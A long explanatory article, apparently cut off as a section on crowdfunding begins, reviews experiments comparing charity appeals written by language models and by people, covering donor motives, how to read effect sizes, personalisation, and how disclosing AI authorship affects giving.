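# Charity appeals written by language models and by people: which persuade better, and how asking for gifts differs from other persuasion

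## What it means for a charity appeal to persuade

A charity appeal is a message that asks for a donation, such as a letter, email, advertisement or social media post. Until recently, people wrote all of them. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to write and converse from large amounts of text, can now draft a charity's appeals or chat with its donors at very little cost. Researchers have begun to test whether LLMs are as good as people at persuading others to give.

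In the experiments so far, AI has matched or beaten human writers when donors did not know who wrote the appeal. In several experiments, the benefit shrank or vanished when donors learned that AI was involved, as in Niu, Wang and colleagues' fundraising experiment, *AI helps until you say it does*. How much these results matter depends on why people give and on what each experiment counted as persuasion.

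### Why people give

Donors give up money, unlike people who change their minds about a carbon tax in an anonymous survey. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) start from this difference in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. Prosocial persuasion means getting people to give up money, time or effort to benefit others. They argue that it works mostly on feelings and motives: empathy, guilt, and moral identity, which is a person's sense of being decent. They cite mixed evidence on whether AI can do this. LLMs score below people on tests of moral competence, but readers sometimes find their relationship advice more empathetic than a person's.

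In economics, a pure altruist wants the charity to have the money and does not care who gives it, so a stranger's gift would please her as much as her own. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that real donors are less purely altruistic. They may give out of sympathy, guilt or social pressure, or because giving itself feels good, which he called the "warm glow".

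DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, turned these motives into an equation. If we leave out gifts by post, a person with a fundraiser on her doorstep chooses the gift g that makes the following sum as large as possible:

U(g) = u(W − g) + a·v(g) − s(g)

Here W is her wealth, so u(W − g) is the use she gets from the money she keeps. The term a·v(g) is her satisfaction from the gift, and a measures how much altruism or warm glow she feels towards this charity. The term s(g) is the discomfort of giving too little while somebody is watching. It is largest when she gives nothing and falls steadily to zero at some respectable amount. So an appeal can raise money by making people care more or by making it more unpleasant to refuse. The charity receives the same money either way, but donors who give only to escape the discomfort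 would rather not have been asked.

Fundraisers' favourite way to make people care is to tell them about one person. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to help somebody with a name, a face or a story more readily than people who appear only as a number. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), the classic study of this effect, also found that teaching people about the bias led them to give less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones.

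The effect does not look solid. If it were, skill at telling moving stories would be worth a lot of money, and the contest between AI and human writers would largely be one of storytelling. Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 study in 2024 and found an effect of zero, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry in an atlas of replication attempts. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people in all. Most of the studies varied how much readers learned about a child in need. Pictures and stories changed what readers felt but did not raise the sums they said they would give. In one study, a personal letter from a child's parents drew smaller pledges than a plain description of a hospital's work.

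Feelings can still matter. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking* describes experiments on AI fundraisers in which changes in donations tracked how much empathic concern people felt, not how competent they thought the fundraiser was. But a more touching appeal does not necessarily raise more money, and an experiment that measures only readers' reactions cannot show whether it does.

### Avoiding the ask

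People also try to avoid appeals. In 2008, DellaVigna and his co-authors sent fundraisers to 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of a well-known local children's hospital and an out-of-state charity that few residents had heard of. Some households got no warning. Others got a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier giving the hour of the visit, and a third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want the visit. On the whole, residents used the warning to avoid the fundraisers, although people who enjoy giving could have used it to make sure they were home. The plain flyer cut the share of households that opened the door by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%.

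The plain flyer barely changed giving. The opt-out box reduced it by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity, and nearly all of the loss was in gifts of $10 or less, the sort that people give to end a conversation. People who avoided the visit almost never gave another way, as only one of the 7,668 households donated by post or online. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated from these patterns that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the unfamiliar charity, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter.

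Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both of the main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Some ringers kept silent. Others tried to catch the shopper's eye, wished them a merry Christmas and said "Please give today." That short request, which contains no information about the charity, raised both the number of givers and the amount given by 45% to 69%. But when only one door had a ringer who spoke, the request also drove nearly a third of the shoppers heading for that door to use another entrance.

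The two teams explain avoidance slightly differently. DellaVigna and his co-authors think people avoid being asked because refusing is itself unpleasant. Andreoni and colleagues think a request arouses empathy, so that people feel good if they give and guilty if they refuse. They think people who know this about themselves keep away from the bell, but concede that both accounts predict much the same behaviour. They also admit two flaws in their experiment: it covered only 16 blocks of time, and they overlooked a third door that shoppers were using. A later replication still found avoidance. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, summarises for fundraisers a review of replications by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. In that review, the power of a direct request holds up, but the identifiable-victim effect does not.

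If three words with no argument in them can increase the money raised by half, then skill at marshalling facts, where one would expect AI to do well, may matter less in fundraising than in a policy debate. Also, nearly all the experiments that compare AI with people use participants who have signed up for a study and read whatever appears on the screen. Such experiments can show how an appeal affects people who read it, but a real charity also loses everyone who deletes the email unopened.

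The participants are also usually giving away the researchers' money. In the first experiment by Caffier and colleagues, 90% of participants gave away at least part of a ten-cent bonus. In the Chicago door-to-door appeals without a flyer, 7% of households gave to the hospital and 5% to the other charity. The settings are too different for a strict comparison, and giving rates in one shouldn't be assumed to hold in the other.

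### Four choices behind every comparison

Whether AI persuades better than people in an experiment depends on the outcome measured, who the AI is compared with, the format of the appeal, and what donors know about its author.

An attitude is what someone thinks of a cause, an intention is what they say they would give, and behaviour is what they actually give or do. *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour* (White, Starfelt Sutton and Zhao, 2023) pooled 117 samples of people deciding whether to donate money, time, blood or organs. Attitudes correlated with intentions at 0.51, and intentions with behaviour at 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.42 shows that intentions account for about 18% of the differences in what people did, so they help predict behaviour but are a poor substitute for measuring it. The gap between stated views and behaviour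 may be wider for AI persuasion, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated.

Many experiments also ask readers to rate how persuasive a text is, which measures their opinion of the text rather than a change in them. In the two experiments by Caffier and his co-authors, the correlations between a post's rating and the money it received were 0.34 and 0.38. The usual measure of behaviour is the bonus donation, in which participants divide a small study payment between themselves and a charity. This is a much better measure than a pledge because the money is real, but people give away a windfall more easily than wages.

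The human baseline, meaning the people whose persuasion the AI has to beat, varies enormously between studies. Caffier and his co-authors used students and graduates with training in the behavioural sciences, and then ordinary Americans who could win $10 for the most effective posts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses much more skilled persuaders, including elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers, who ask strangers for donations or support for a living. The canvassers in one of its studies had typically held some 10,000 such conversations. An AI that beats lay writers is good news for a small charity whose volunteers write its posts, but a large charity that pays an agency learns little from that result.

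A charity appeal can be a static message, which the recipient reads but cannot answer, or a dialogue, in which the persuader responds to what the recipient says. Dialogue gives the persuader more information, because an objection is a clue to what might change the person's mind. It also restores some of the social pressure of being asked in person at the door. That pressure may be weaker when a machine is asking, since most people can probably close a chat window without feeling rude.

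Experimenters who conceal who wrote an appeal are testing the text itself. If they reveal that an AI wrote, edited or delivered it, which researchers call disclosure, the result also reflects donors' opinion of AI. A charity that plans to be open about its methods needs results from experiments with disclosure.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 3,000 people each receive $1 and may give any part of it to a charity. A control group of 1,000 reads something unrelated and gives 40 cents on average. Another 1,000 read an appeal written by a person and give an average of 46 cents, and the last 1,000 read an appeal written by an AI and give an average of 50 cents.

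The control group gave 40% of the bonus. The human appeal raised giving by 6 percentage points, to 46%, and the AI appeal raised it by 10, to 50%. The AI's lead of 4 percentage points can also be correctly described as raising about 9% more money than the human appeal, since 4 is about 9% of 46, but this makes the difference sound bigger.

Without the control group, we could compare the two appeals but not tell whether either one increased giving. If people who read no appeal had given 50 cents, the AI's appeal would still have raised more than the human's, but only because the human's reduced giving while the AI's had no effect.

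A gap of 4 cents also means more if people give similar amounts than if some give everything and others nothing. The standardised effect size, d, accounts for this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual gifts vary. If the standard deviation here is 40 cents, d is 6/40, or 0.15, for the human appeal against the control group, 0.25 for the AI appeal against the control group, and 0.10 for the AI appeal against the human one. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Group size matters too, because chance alone could easily produce a 4-cent gap with two hundred people in each group but would rarely do so with a thousand.

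Fundraising techniques usually have small effects. In *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations*, Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2022) gathered 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies. Using the reviews that had pooled their results, they estimated the average effect of a technique as a correlation of 0.08, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.12. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.16, close to that of the invented human appeal. They are not certain that the estimate reflects the true effect, and it may well be too high, since Bekkers and his co-authors find that replications consistently give weaker results than the original studies. If using a tried technique improves so little on using none, there is little reason to expect a large difference between two competent appeals.

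In another version of the example, each person still has $1 but reads two appeals side by side, one written by a human for one charity and one written by an AI for another, and divides the dollar between the two charities and herself. On average, people give 22 cents to the first charity and 26 cents to the second, so 54% of the 48 cents given goes to the charity with the AI's appeal. This doesn't show whether AI appeals increase total giving, because everyone saw the same mix of appeals. People may have decided to give about 48 cents before reading, and used the appeals only to choose where it went. In that case, if both charities used the AI, each would get 24 cents and the total would stay the same. It is also possible that the total would rise.

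Caffier and his co-authors ran experiments of this form, with six posts and ten cents. Among participants who gave anything, the AI's posts received 52.7% of the donated money in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second, and the human posts received the rest. A single charity competing with others on the same page benefits from a larger share. Testing whether AI makes people more generous overall would require showing some people only AI appeals and others only human ones, then comparing the total each group gave.

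The total raised can stay about the same even when an appeal changes both how many people give and how much they give. Telling people that "even a penny will help" brings in more donors but makes the average gift smaller. Of the reviews that Saeri and colleagues collected on this phrase, one found that the charity raised the same amount of money and another that it raised slightly more. Researchers would have judged the phrase a success if they had counted only the donors, and advised charities to drop it if they had looked only at the size of the gifts.

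## Short social media appeals: the Tilburg experiments

In two experiments, Caffier and colleagues, all at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, showed American readers appeals by an AI and by people on the same page, hid the writers' names, and let the readers hand out real money. To their knowledge, nobody had compared the two this way before. The AI's appeals did slightly better both times.

### Six posts and ten cents

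The researchers recruited readers on Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and matched them to the US population by sex, age and politics. Each reader earned $1 plus a ten-cent bonus. After dropping people who seemed to be answering carelessly, they had 658 readers in the first experiment and 642 in the second.

Readers first gave their age, sex, political leaning and degree of religious belief. The researchers used the answers to sort them into 24 profiles, based on three age groups, two sexes, left or right politics, and whether they were religious. Each reader then saw a page of six mock Twitter/X posts in which six real American cancer research charities asked for donations. People had written three of the posts and an AI had written the other three. Each set of three had a generic post, a personalised post meant to fit the reader's profile, and a falsely personalised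 post meant to fit the opposite profile. For example, an older, right-leaning, religious man would see a falsely personalised post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

The charities with AI-written posts varied from reader to reader, and the posts appeared in random order. Readers divided their ten cents between themselves and the charities however they liked. They also clicked Like, Neutral or Dislike under each post and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7 on three questions, such as whether it made them want to donate.

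All six charities fund cancer research, and the researchers picked ones whose names didn't suggest any politics or religion. This makes the effect of the wording easier to isolate, but it also makes the wording matter more than it usually would, because people choosing between six cancer charities have little else to base their choice on. If they were choosing between a cancer charity and an animal sanctuary, they would probably have a preference before reading the appeals.

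The AI was gpt-4.5-preview, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that is well behind those of late 2026. The researchers asked it for a persuasive post of at most 280 characters encouraging donations to a named charity. The prompt allowed emotional language, ruled out false claims and required a clear call to donate now. For the personalised posts, the researchers added a sentence telling the AI to suit its tone, language and message to a specified audience, such as young, female, religious and left-wing people. They gave it no examples of good appeals and left every setting at its default, which is about as much help as a busy charity volunteer would give it.

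Sixteen students and graduates with training in the behavioural sciences wrote the human posts for the first experiment, from the same instructions. They could look things up online but could not use an LLM. The researchers wanted two versions of every post for each charity and profile, or 300 posts in total. That is about 19 per writer, so the last ones were probably less fresh than the first.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to give human writers a better chance. They hired 164 Americans on Prolific, who wrote 327 posts. For the personalised posts, these writers only had to appeal to people like themselves, and the writers of the ten most effective posts each won $10. The researchers recruited new readers but reused the AI's posts from the first experiment, so if those posts happened to be unusually good, the AI had the same advantage in both experiments.

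### What readers did with the money

The table gives the averages that Caffier and colleagues report. The cents per reader follow from the percentages.

| | AI, first experiment | People, first experiment | AI, second experiment | People, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus that each post received | 14.2% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Cents per reader for all three posts | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
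| Share of the donated money | 52.7% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Like score (−1 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

In the first experiment, the average AI post received 14.2% of a reader's ten-cent bonus, or 1.42 cents, and the average human post received 1.27 cents. Each reader saw three posts of each kind, so on average readers gave about 4.3 cents to the AI posts and 3.8 cents to the human posts, and kept 1.9 cents. The AI posts received less than half a cent more per reader, or about $3 more from all 658 readers. In the second experiment, the difference was just over 0.8 cents per reader, or about $5.40 from 642 readers.

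An extra $5.40 is small in absolute terms, but the AI's posts raised about 12% more than the human posts in the first experiment and 27% more in the second. A 27% increase would be valuable to a charity if it carried over to gifts of $50, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it would.

The AI's lead was small compared with how much gifts varied. In the second experiment, AI posts received an average of 0.28 cents more than human posts, and the standard deviation of the gift to a post was about 2.2 cents, which gives a d of about 0.13. The author of a post accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variation in gifts, compared with about 3% for how religious the reader was.

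Still, the AI's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which readers took part. If the AI's posts were really no better, a gap as large as the one in the second experiment would turn up about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

The AI's advantage was larger in ratings than in donations. In the second experiment, its posts led by about 0.3 standard deviations in likes and 0.2 in persuasiveness, but by 0.13 in donations. These results suggest that a charity choosing posts by likes would be right to pick the AI's but would overestimate the extra donations. Ratings can also change without donations changing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about charitable giving in which changes to an AI's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but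 did not consistently alter their donations.

### How the AI's posts differed

Caffier and colleagues also used software to measure the posts' reading difficulty and count types of words. The AI's posts were harder to read than the human ones. Their words were longer, with a d of more than 2 in both experiments. If word length follows a bell curve, the average AI post had longer words than about 98% of the human posts. The AI also repeated itself less and used more positive and more moral language (d of about 1 for each). It used about as much negative language as people did, so these counts give no sign that it won by frightening or upsetting readers.

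The software also scores texts for "authenticity", and here the AI's posts came out somewhat lower. Readers preferred them anyway.

The analysis cannot show whether charities should use longer or more cheerful words. The researchers compared whole AI posts with whole human ones and did not vary word length or tone separately, and the AI's posts combined all these features. The positive language may have raised money in spite of the long words. Or neither may have mattered, and the AI may have had better ideas about what to say, which a word counter would miss. A test would have to change only the tone or only the vocabulary of the same post and measure whether gifts changed.

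Length alone probably does not explain why the AI's posts did better than those of both human groups. The AI's posts averaged 36 words, which was shorter than the trained writers' average of 39 but longer than the lay writers' 30. Length may have contributed to the AI's larger lead over the lay writers, but those writers also differed from the trained ones in other ways.

Caffier and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which they call speculative. People make typos, so the AI's text may look more polished and therefore more credible. The AI may have picked up techniques such as urgency from the huge number of appeals in its training data, while any one person knows only a few. Or its moral language may appeal to the motives that make people give. The data don't favour any one explanation over the others.

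### Fitting the post to the reader

If an AI can write one appeal for almost nothing, it can also write a different appeal for every donor. In theory, this should help, because people may read a message more carefully when it seems relevant to them and may trust it more when it seems to come from people like them. But few experiments on AI persuasion had tried it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation.

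The two Tilburg experiments gave different results on whether personalisation raises money. In the first, personalised posts did no better than generic ones (d = 0.02). In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus per post, against 11.1% for generic posts, a statistically significant difference.

Caffier and colleagues think the change came from the human writers, who had to imagine many kinds of reader in the first experiment but wrote for people like themselves in the second, a much easier task. But this can't explain why the AI's posts, which were the same in both experiments, gained at least as much from personalisation in the second as the human posts did. Neither gain was significant by itself (p = 0.059 for the AI and 0.151 for people). Chance seems at least as good an explanation, and a third experiment would be the obvious way to settle it.

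False personalisation had a clearer effect, though mostly on the ratings. These are the second experiment's averages:

| | Generic | Personalised | Falsely personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of AI posts | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Like score of AI posts | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Like score of human posts | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Readers found the AI's posts clearly less persuasive and liked them less when they were written for the wrong sort of person, but barely reacted when human writers did the same. In the first experiment, too, readers rated the AI's falsely personalised posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (d = 0.34), while the human posts did not differ significantly. Even so, the AI's falsely personalised posts rated about as well as the best human ones.

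The most likely reason is that the AI tailored its posts more heavily. If an AI asked to address young, left-leaning, non-religious women fills 280 characters with signals to them, an elderly conservative who reads the post will notice that it is not for him. The mismatch does little harm if a human writer given the same instruction produces roughly the post they would have written for anybody. In the second experiment the human writers had even less reason to be explicit, because they could write what would persuade themselves without mentioning age, politics or religion.

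Other work supports the idea that models change their writing a good deal when they know the audience. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked three LLMs to write climate messages for men, women and four age groups. Islam scored each message with this index:

(H − L)/(H + L) + (C − D)/(C + D) + 0.1·n

Here H is the number of verbs that show people as active, L the number that show them as passive, C the number of words that express certainty ("must"), D the number that express doubt ("might"), and n the number of commands. A high score means a forceful message, not necessarily a persuasive one. Messages for men scored higher than messages for women, which had more warmth and more hedging. The differences grew when the prompt specified a theme and a region. The models thus relied on stereotypes, and a reader who does not fit the stereotype might well be irritated by the result.

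But Islam's study had no human writers for comparison, and Caffier and colleagues do not report a measure of how heavily the AI tailored its posts. They asked the human writers how much they had adapted each post to each trait, but a writer's own estimate is a poor guide to what readers notice. A more useful test would show the posts to strangers and ask them to guess the intended audience. If they guessed right far more often for the AI's posts, the explanation would look strong.

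Falsely personalised AI posts did worse than generic ones on likes and ratings, which supports Caffier and colleagues' advice that fundraisers who doubt their data should use generic text. But the experiments did not show that falsely personalised posts raised less money than generic ones. In the second experiment, falsely personalised posts received 11.0% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%. In the first, the gap between them was too small to be significant. Falsely personalised posts did raise less than correctly personalised ones in that experiment, but this was no more evident for the AI's posts than for the human ones.

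The false profiles were also a worst case, since they reversed the reader's sex, politics and religion, and usually age. A charity's database is more likely to have one of these wrong than all of them, so ordinary errors may well do even less harm than the ratings suggest.

Political experiments still give some reason to take the penalty seriously. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four policy issues as participants took the survey. Compared with a control group, generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points, correctly tailored messages by 4.8, and messages tailored to the wrong traits by 3.1, half the generic effect. Among the three types, only the gap between the generic and wrongly tailored messages was significant. Giving the model nine facts about a person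 worked no better than giving it one.

Readers also penalise human writers for this mistake. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, found that voters rarely preferred appeals aimed at their own group to broad ones. Voters who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting. Heavy tailoring therefore seems risky whoever does it, and the Tilburg writers may have avoided the risk only because they tailored so lightly.

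*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* offers evidence on the other side. In its four studies, two of them with AI-written ads, people found political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. These were small effects on ratings, however, and the Tilburg results show that a post's ratings can change a good deal while the amount people give hardly changes.

### Tailored posts on a real platform

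The Tilburg researchers showed their readers all six posts. On a real social media site, an algorithm selects who sees a post, based partly on its text.

For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms in the UK to promote a newspaper article about travel. For each of four audiences (men, women, young adults and older adults), they ran five versions: a picture with no text, one with a broad AI-written text, and three with AI-written texts tailored in different ways. They counted likes, comments, shares and saves.

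Tailoring did not reliably help. Among older adults, 19% of those who saw the broad version engaged with it, compared with 14% of those who saw the version in language meant to suit their age. Yet other older adults surveyed by the researchers most often picked the age-tailored version as likely to appeal to their peers. Among women, the picture without text did about as well as the three tailored versions and better than the broad one.

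The researchers then ran the ads again without telling Meta whom to target. With the picture alone, 14% of the audience was 55 or older. When they added language tailored to older people, that share fell to 8%. A charity that rewrites its post for older people could therefore reach fewer of them, and experiments like those at Tilburg would not show this.

This ad promoted reading about travel, and liking an ad takes much less commitment than donating money. Meta's algorithm also chose different people to see each version, so the differences in engagement partly reflect who saw the ads. Before the researchers specified how to tailor the ads, the models did so inconsistently, with some ads addressing the audience directly and others showing no tailoring. So not every combination of model and prompt produces the heavy tailoring that seems to explain the Tilburg ratings.

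### Dividing gifts or increasing them

Every reader in the Tilburg experiments saw appeals from both the AI and people, so the results show how readers divided their gifts, not whether the AI's posts led anyone to give more. Readers in the first experiment gave away 81% of the bonus, which left little room for an increase, and some of them would surely have given without reading any post. In the second experiment, the human posts received less than before, the AI's posts received slightly less, and the total fell to 71%. This could mean that weaker posts reduce giving overall, since readers with a fixed sum to hand out would have given the difference to the AI's posts. But the two experiments used different readers, who were not assigned at random, so the fall could just as easily reflect who signed up.

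Showing all six posts together may also have widened the AI's lead. A clumsy sentence looks worse beside a polished one, and readers who have to choose between six similar charities may decide by small differences in style that they would never notice in a single post. Caffier and colleagues acknowledge that people on social media normally see appeals one at a time, among posts about other things, and that the readers were giving away the researchers' money rather than their own.

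The researchers checked their donation results in two ways. Their main statistical model allows for some readers being more generous than others, but otherwise treats the six gifts as separate decisions, even though a cent given to one charity leaves one less for the others. They therefore also analysed the proportions in which each reader divided the bonus. The second check accounted for each post's position on the page, in case readers gave more to whatever came first. Neither check changed their conclusion. But both used choices between appeals shown side by side, so they don't show what would happen if each reader saw only one.

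The checks also don't address the choice of texts. The statistical model allows for differences between readers and between charities, but not between writers or individual posts. Hundreds of readers saw the same few texts. All the AI's generic posts, for instance, came from a set of twelve, two for each charity. If three of the twelve happened to be exceptionally good, they would raise the AI's average, and adding readers would not correct for that. The p-values are therefore evidence that other readers would probably prefer these AI posts to these human posts, but weaker evidence about the next twelve posts the AI writes or about another sixteen graduates. A model that treated the texts and writers as samples from larger populations would probably give less certain results.

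This is less worrying for the human side, because in the second experiment the AI beat 164 new writers as well as the original 16. The researchers could easily check the AI side by generating another 300 posts with several models and prompts instead of one, which would take minutes.

None of the human writers were professional copywriters. Caffier and colleagues defend this choice because volunteers, researchers and office staff write many charities' posts and will probably continue to. That is reasonable, but the study's writers also knew little about the charities beyond what they could find online, whereas a charity's own staff know whom it has helped and what last year's donations paid for. An AI could use such facts too if somebody put them in the prompt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later compared AI with professional canvassers, but in live conversation,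 which takes different skills.

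## Fundraising letters and advertisements written by people, by AI and by both

Readers in the Tilburg experiments always saw other charities on the same page, so a better post could take money from those charities without anyone giving more. A fundraising letter usually arrives alone. Niu and colleagues tested letters in an experiment published in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* and found that those written by AI and those written by people raised donations by similar amounts. In an experiment on advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), AI's ads and people's ads also performed about equally, but the ads hardly seem to have affected giving.

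### Four kinds of letter

Niu and colleagues' experiment used letters written by people, letters written by an AI, and edited versions of both, in which the AI revised a person's letter or a person revised the AI's. Some participants learned where their letter came from and others did not.

Among participants who didn't know how the letters were written, all four kinds of letter raised similar amounts, and editing made no obvious difference. A charity could apparently have AI write the first draft, edit a person's draft or write the whole letter, and still raise about as much as before. Because using AI costs almost nothing, the charity would be slightly better off.

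But the gain disappeared when participants learned that AI was involved, whether it had written the letters or only edited them. These results suggest that a fundraiser who writes her own letter and has an AI edit it gains almost nothing, and that the letter loses its whole effect if she discloses the editing. Marquette Today's *How AI can help and hurt when people fundraise* (2024) reports a similar pattern in medical crowdfunding, where AI improved appeals but disclosing its use reduced trust.

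Disclosing the use of AI doesn't change the letter's text, so the loss must come from how donors react to the disclosure. They may think the letter is insincere, or that the charity didn't care enough to write to them itself. If they object to the lack of effort, it is harder to explain why a letter written by a person and only edited by AI did no better than one written by AI.

### How similar is "similar"?

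Four letters can all beat no letter without being equally good. Suppose again that people have $1 each and give 40 cents on average if they get no letter, with a standard deviation of 40 cents. This time each group has 200 people. A letter by a person and a letter by an AI both raise the average gift to 50 cents.

The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such groups varies by chance, is 40 × √(2/200), or 4 cents. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Each letter's gain of 10 cents has an interval from about 2 to 18 cents, so both letters clearly work. But the interval for the difference between the letters runs from −8 to +8 cents, so the AI's letter might really add 14 cents and the person's only 6, or the reverse. The researchers could truthfully report that both letters work and have similar effects, but a charity still would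 not know which to send.

To show that the letters are equally good, researchers would first have to decide how large a gap matters. To rule out a gap of more than 2 cents in this example, they would need about 3,100 people in each group. "Similar" results from a much smaller experiment mean that neither letter has a huge advantage.

If the people who got no letter happened to be less generous than the others, every letter would look more effective than it is, but the comparison between letters would not change.

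A direct comparison of the same letter with and without disclosure is better evidence of disclosure's effect than a significant gain in one case and an insignificant gain in the other. Suppose that people in the example give 46 cents when they know an AI wrote the letter. The gain is then 6 cents, with an interval from −2 to 14, so it is not statistically significant. But it is only 4 cents smaller than the gain without disclosure, a difference that could easily be chance. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, the gain vanished both for letters that AI wrote and for letters it edited, which makes it less likely that one odd group of participants produced the result.

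### Advertisements for the WWF

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) let people writing charity ads choose how much help to take from an AI. They mainly wanted to know whether writers who find the AI poor in one language will use it less in another. They then tested the finished ads on donors.

The writers were Prolific workers whose jobs involve writing, including teachers, journalists, copywriters and translators. They had to write at least 70 words asking for donations to the WWF, and the most persuasive ads earned bonuses of up to £10. Thirty-two bilingual writers each used an AI writing tool to write one ad in English and one in Spanish, with half of them starting in English. Other writers wrote 16 ads in each language without AI. The 96 ads averaged 182 words, about five times the length of the Tilburg posts.

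The tool ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Writers could ask it for a draft, have it continue a sentence by a few words, or apply one of six "recipes" to a passage. One recipe added a personal story about what happens when people don't donate, and another added statistics about the good that donations do. The team took the recipes from research on charity advertising, but writers mostly ignored them and asked for drafts.

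Tests had shown that the model followed instructions better in English than in Spanish. Writers who began in English asked it for English drafts 28 times in all, while those who began in Spanish asked for only ten when they moved on to English, although the English tool was the same. The English ads by those who began in Spanish also resembled the AI's text less. Biswas and colleagues say these writers violated "choice independence", the principle that a choice in one task should not depend on experience with an unrelated one. But their choice may have been reasonable, because someone who has just watched a tool struggle in Spanish has some reason to doubt it in English, at least until she tries it. Each group also had only 16 writers, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference.

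In the second experiment, 720 people living in the US each read one text in their native language and divided £1.50 between themselves and the WWF. The researchers split them into nine groups of 80. Four groups read ads in English and four read ads in Spanish. In each language, one group read ads written by people alone, one read ads written by AI alone, and two read ads written by people using AI. The ninth group read the WWF's mission statement in English.

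Participants gave £518 in all, or about 72p each, and 79% of them gave something. Average donations barely differed between groups. The language the writers had started in made no difference, so their reluctance to use the AI did not reduce donations to the WWF. Ads by AI alone did about as well as ads by people using AI.

They also did about as well as the mission statement, so writers with a bonus at stake could not improve on a plain description of the charity, with or without AI. The tie in Niu and colleagues' experiment was different, because every kind of letter raised money when donors knew nothing about its author. The WWF is famous, and readers may have made up their minds about it before they saw an ad. If so, better writing, whether by a person or an AI, was unlikely to make much difference.

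The one group that stood out read English ads written by people alone. Of its 80 members, 25 gave nothing, compared with 13 of the 80 who read the mission statement (p = 0.026). Biswas and colleagues describe this as minor evidence that unaided writers put some readers off. But nine groups and two measures of giving allow many comparisons, so one p-value of this size is not surprising. Average gifts did not clearly differ.

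### Readers who suspected AI

After the participants had chosen their donations, the researchers asked them whether a person or an AI had written the text. The participants' guesses were about as accurate as chance. About 57% of those whose text involved no AI thought an AI had written it, compared with 54% of those whose text involved AI. Even when AI had written the whole ad, 42% thought a person had written it.

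Participants who suspected that AI had written the text were nearly 50% more likely to give nothing. Their average gift was also lower, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.1). Almost all of the effect came from Spanish-speaking women. Those who thought a person had written the text gave 94p on average, and 6% gave nothing. Those who thought AI had written it gave 73p on average, and 23% gave nothing. Spanish-speaking men showed a much weaker tendency in the same direction, and English speakers of either sex showed none.

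This does not show that suspecting AI made these women less generous, because the researchers did not control what anybody believed and asked about authorship only after the donation. A woman who found the ad unconvincing might have kept her money and then, for the same reason, guessed that a machine wrote it.

The effect was concentrated among Spanish-speaking women, which is another reason for doubt, because dividing participants by sex and language gives researchers four chances to find a striking result. Biswas and colleagues suggest that women may react more strongly because they care more about giving. Women gave 83p on average in this experiment and men gave 56p. That would not explain why English-speaking women didn't react at all, and the team says it cannot explain the difference between the languages from its data. The result needs repeating with a new group of Spanish-speaking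 women before any charity acts on it.

Niu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that beliefs about AI change giving, because the researchers chose which donors to tell about the letter's author. The guesses about the WWF ads still help to interpret it, because donors who are told nothing may not assume that a person wrote the letter. If the people who received letters were as suspicious as the WWF's readers, more than half of those who weren't told would have said "AI" if asked, yet the letters worked on them. Being told may matter more than suspecting, perhaps because most readers don't wonder who wrote a charity letter until somebody brings it up.

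Readers of the human-written texts guessed "AI" at least as often as readers of the other texts did. If suspecting AI does make people give less, a charity that writes its appeals without AI could still lose donations from people who dislike AI.

### Rewriting crowdfunding pitches

Many appeals come from people who have never raised money before. On the crowdfunding website GoFundMe, patients and their families ask strangers to help with medical bills. Knight, Liu and Kornish (2025), in *Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences*, asked what sort of story works best there and used an LLM to test their answer.

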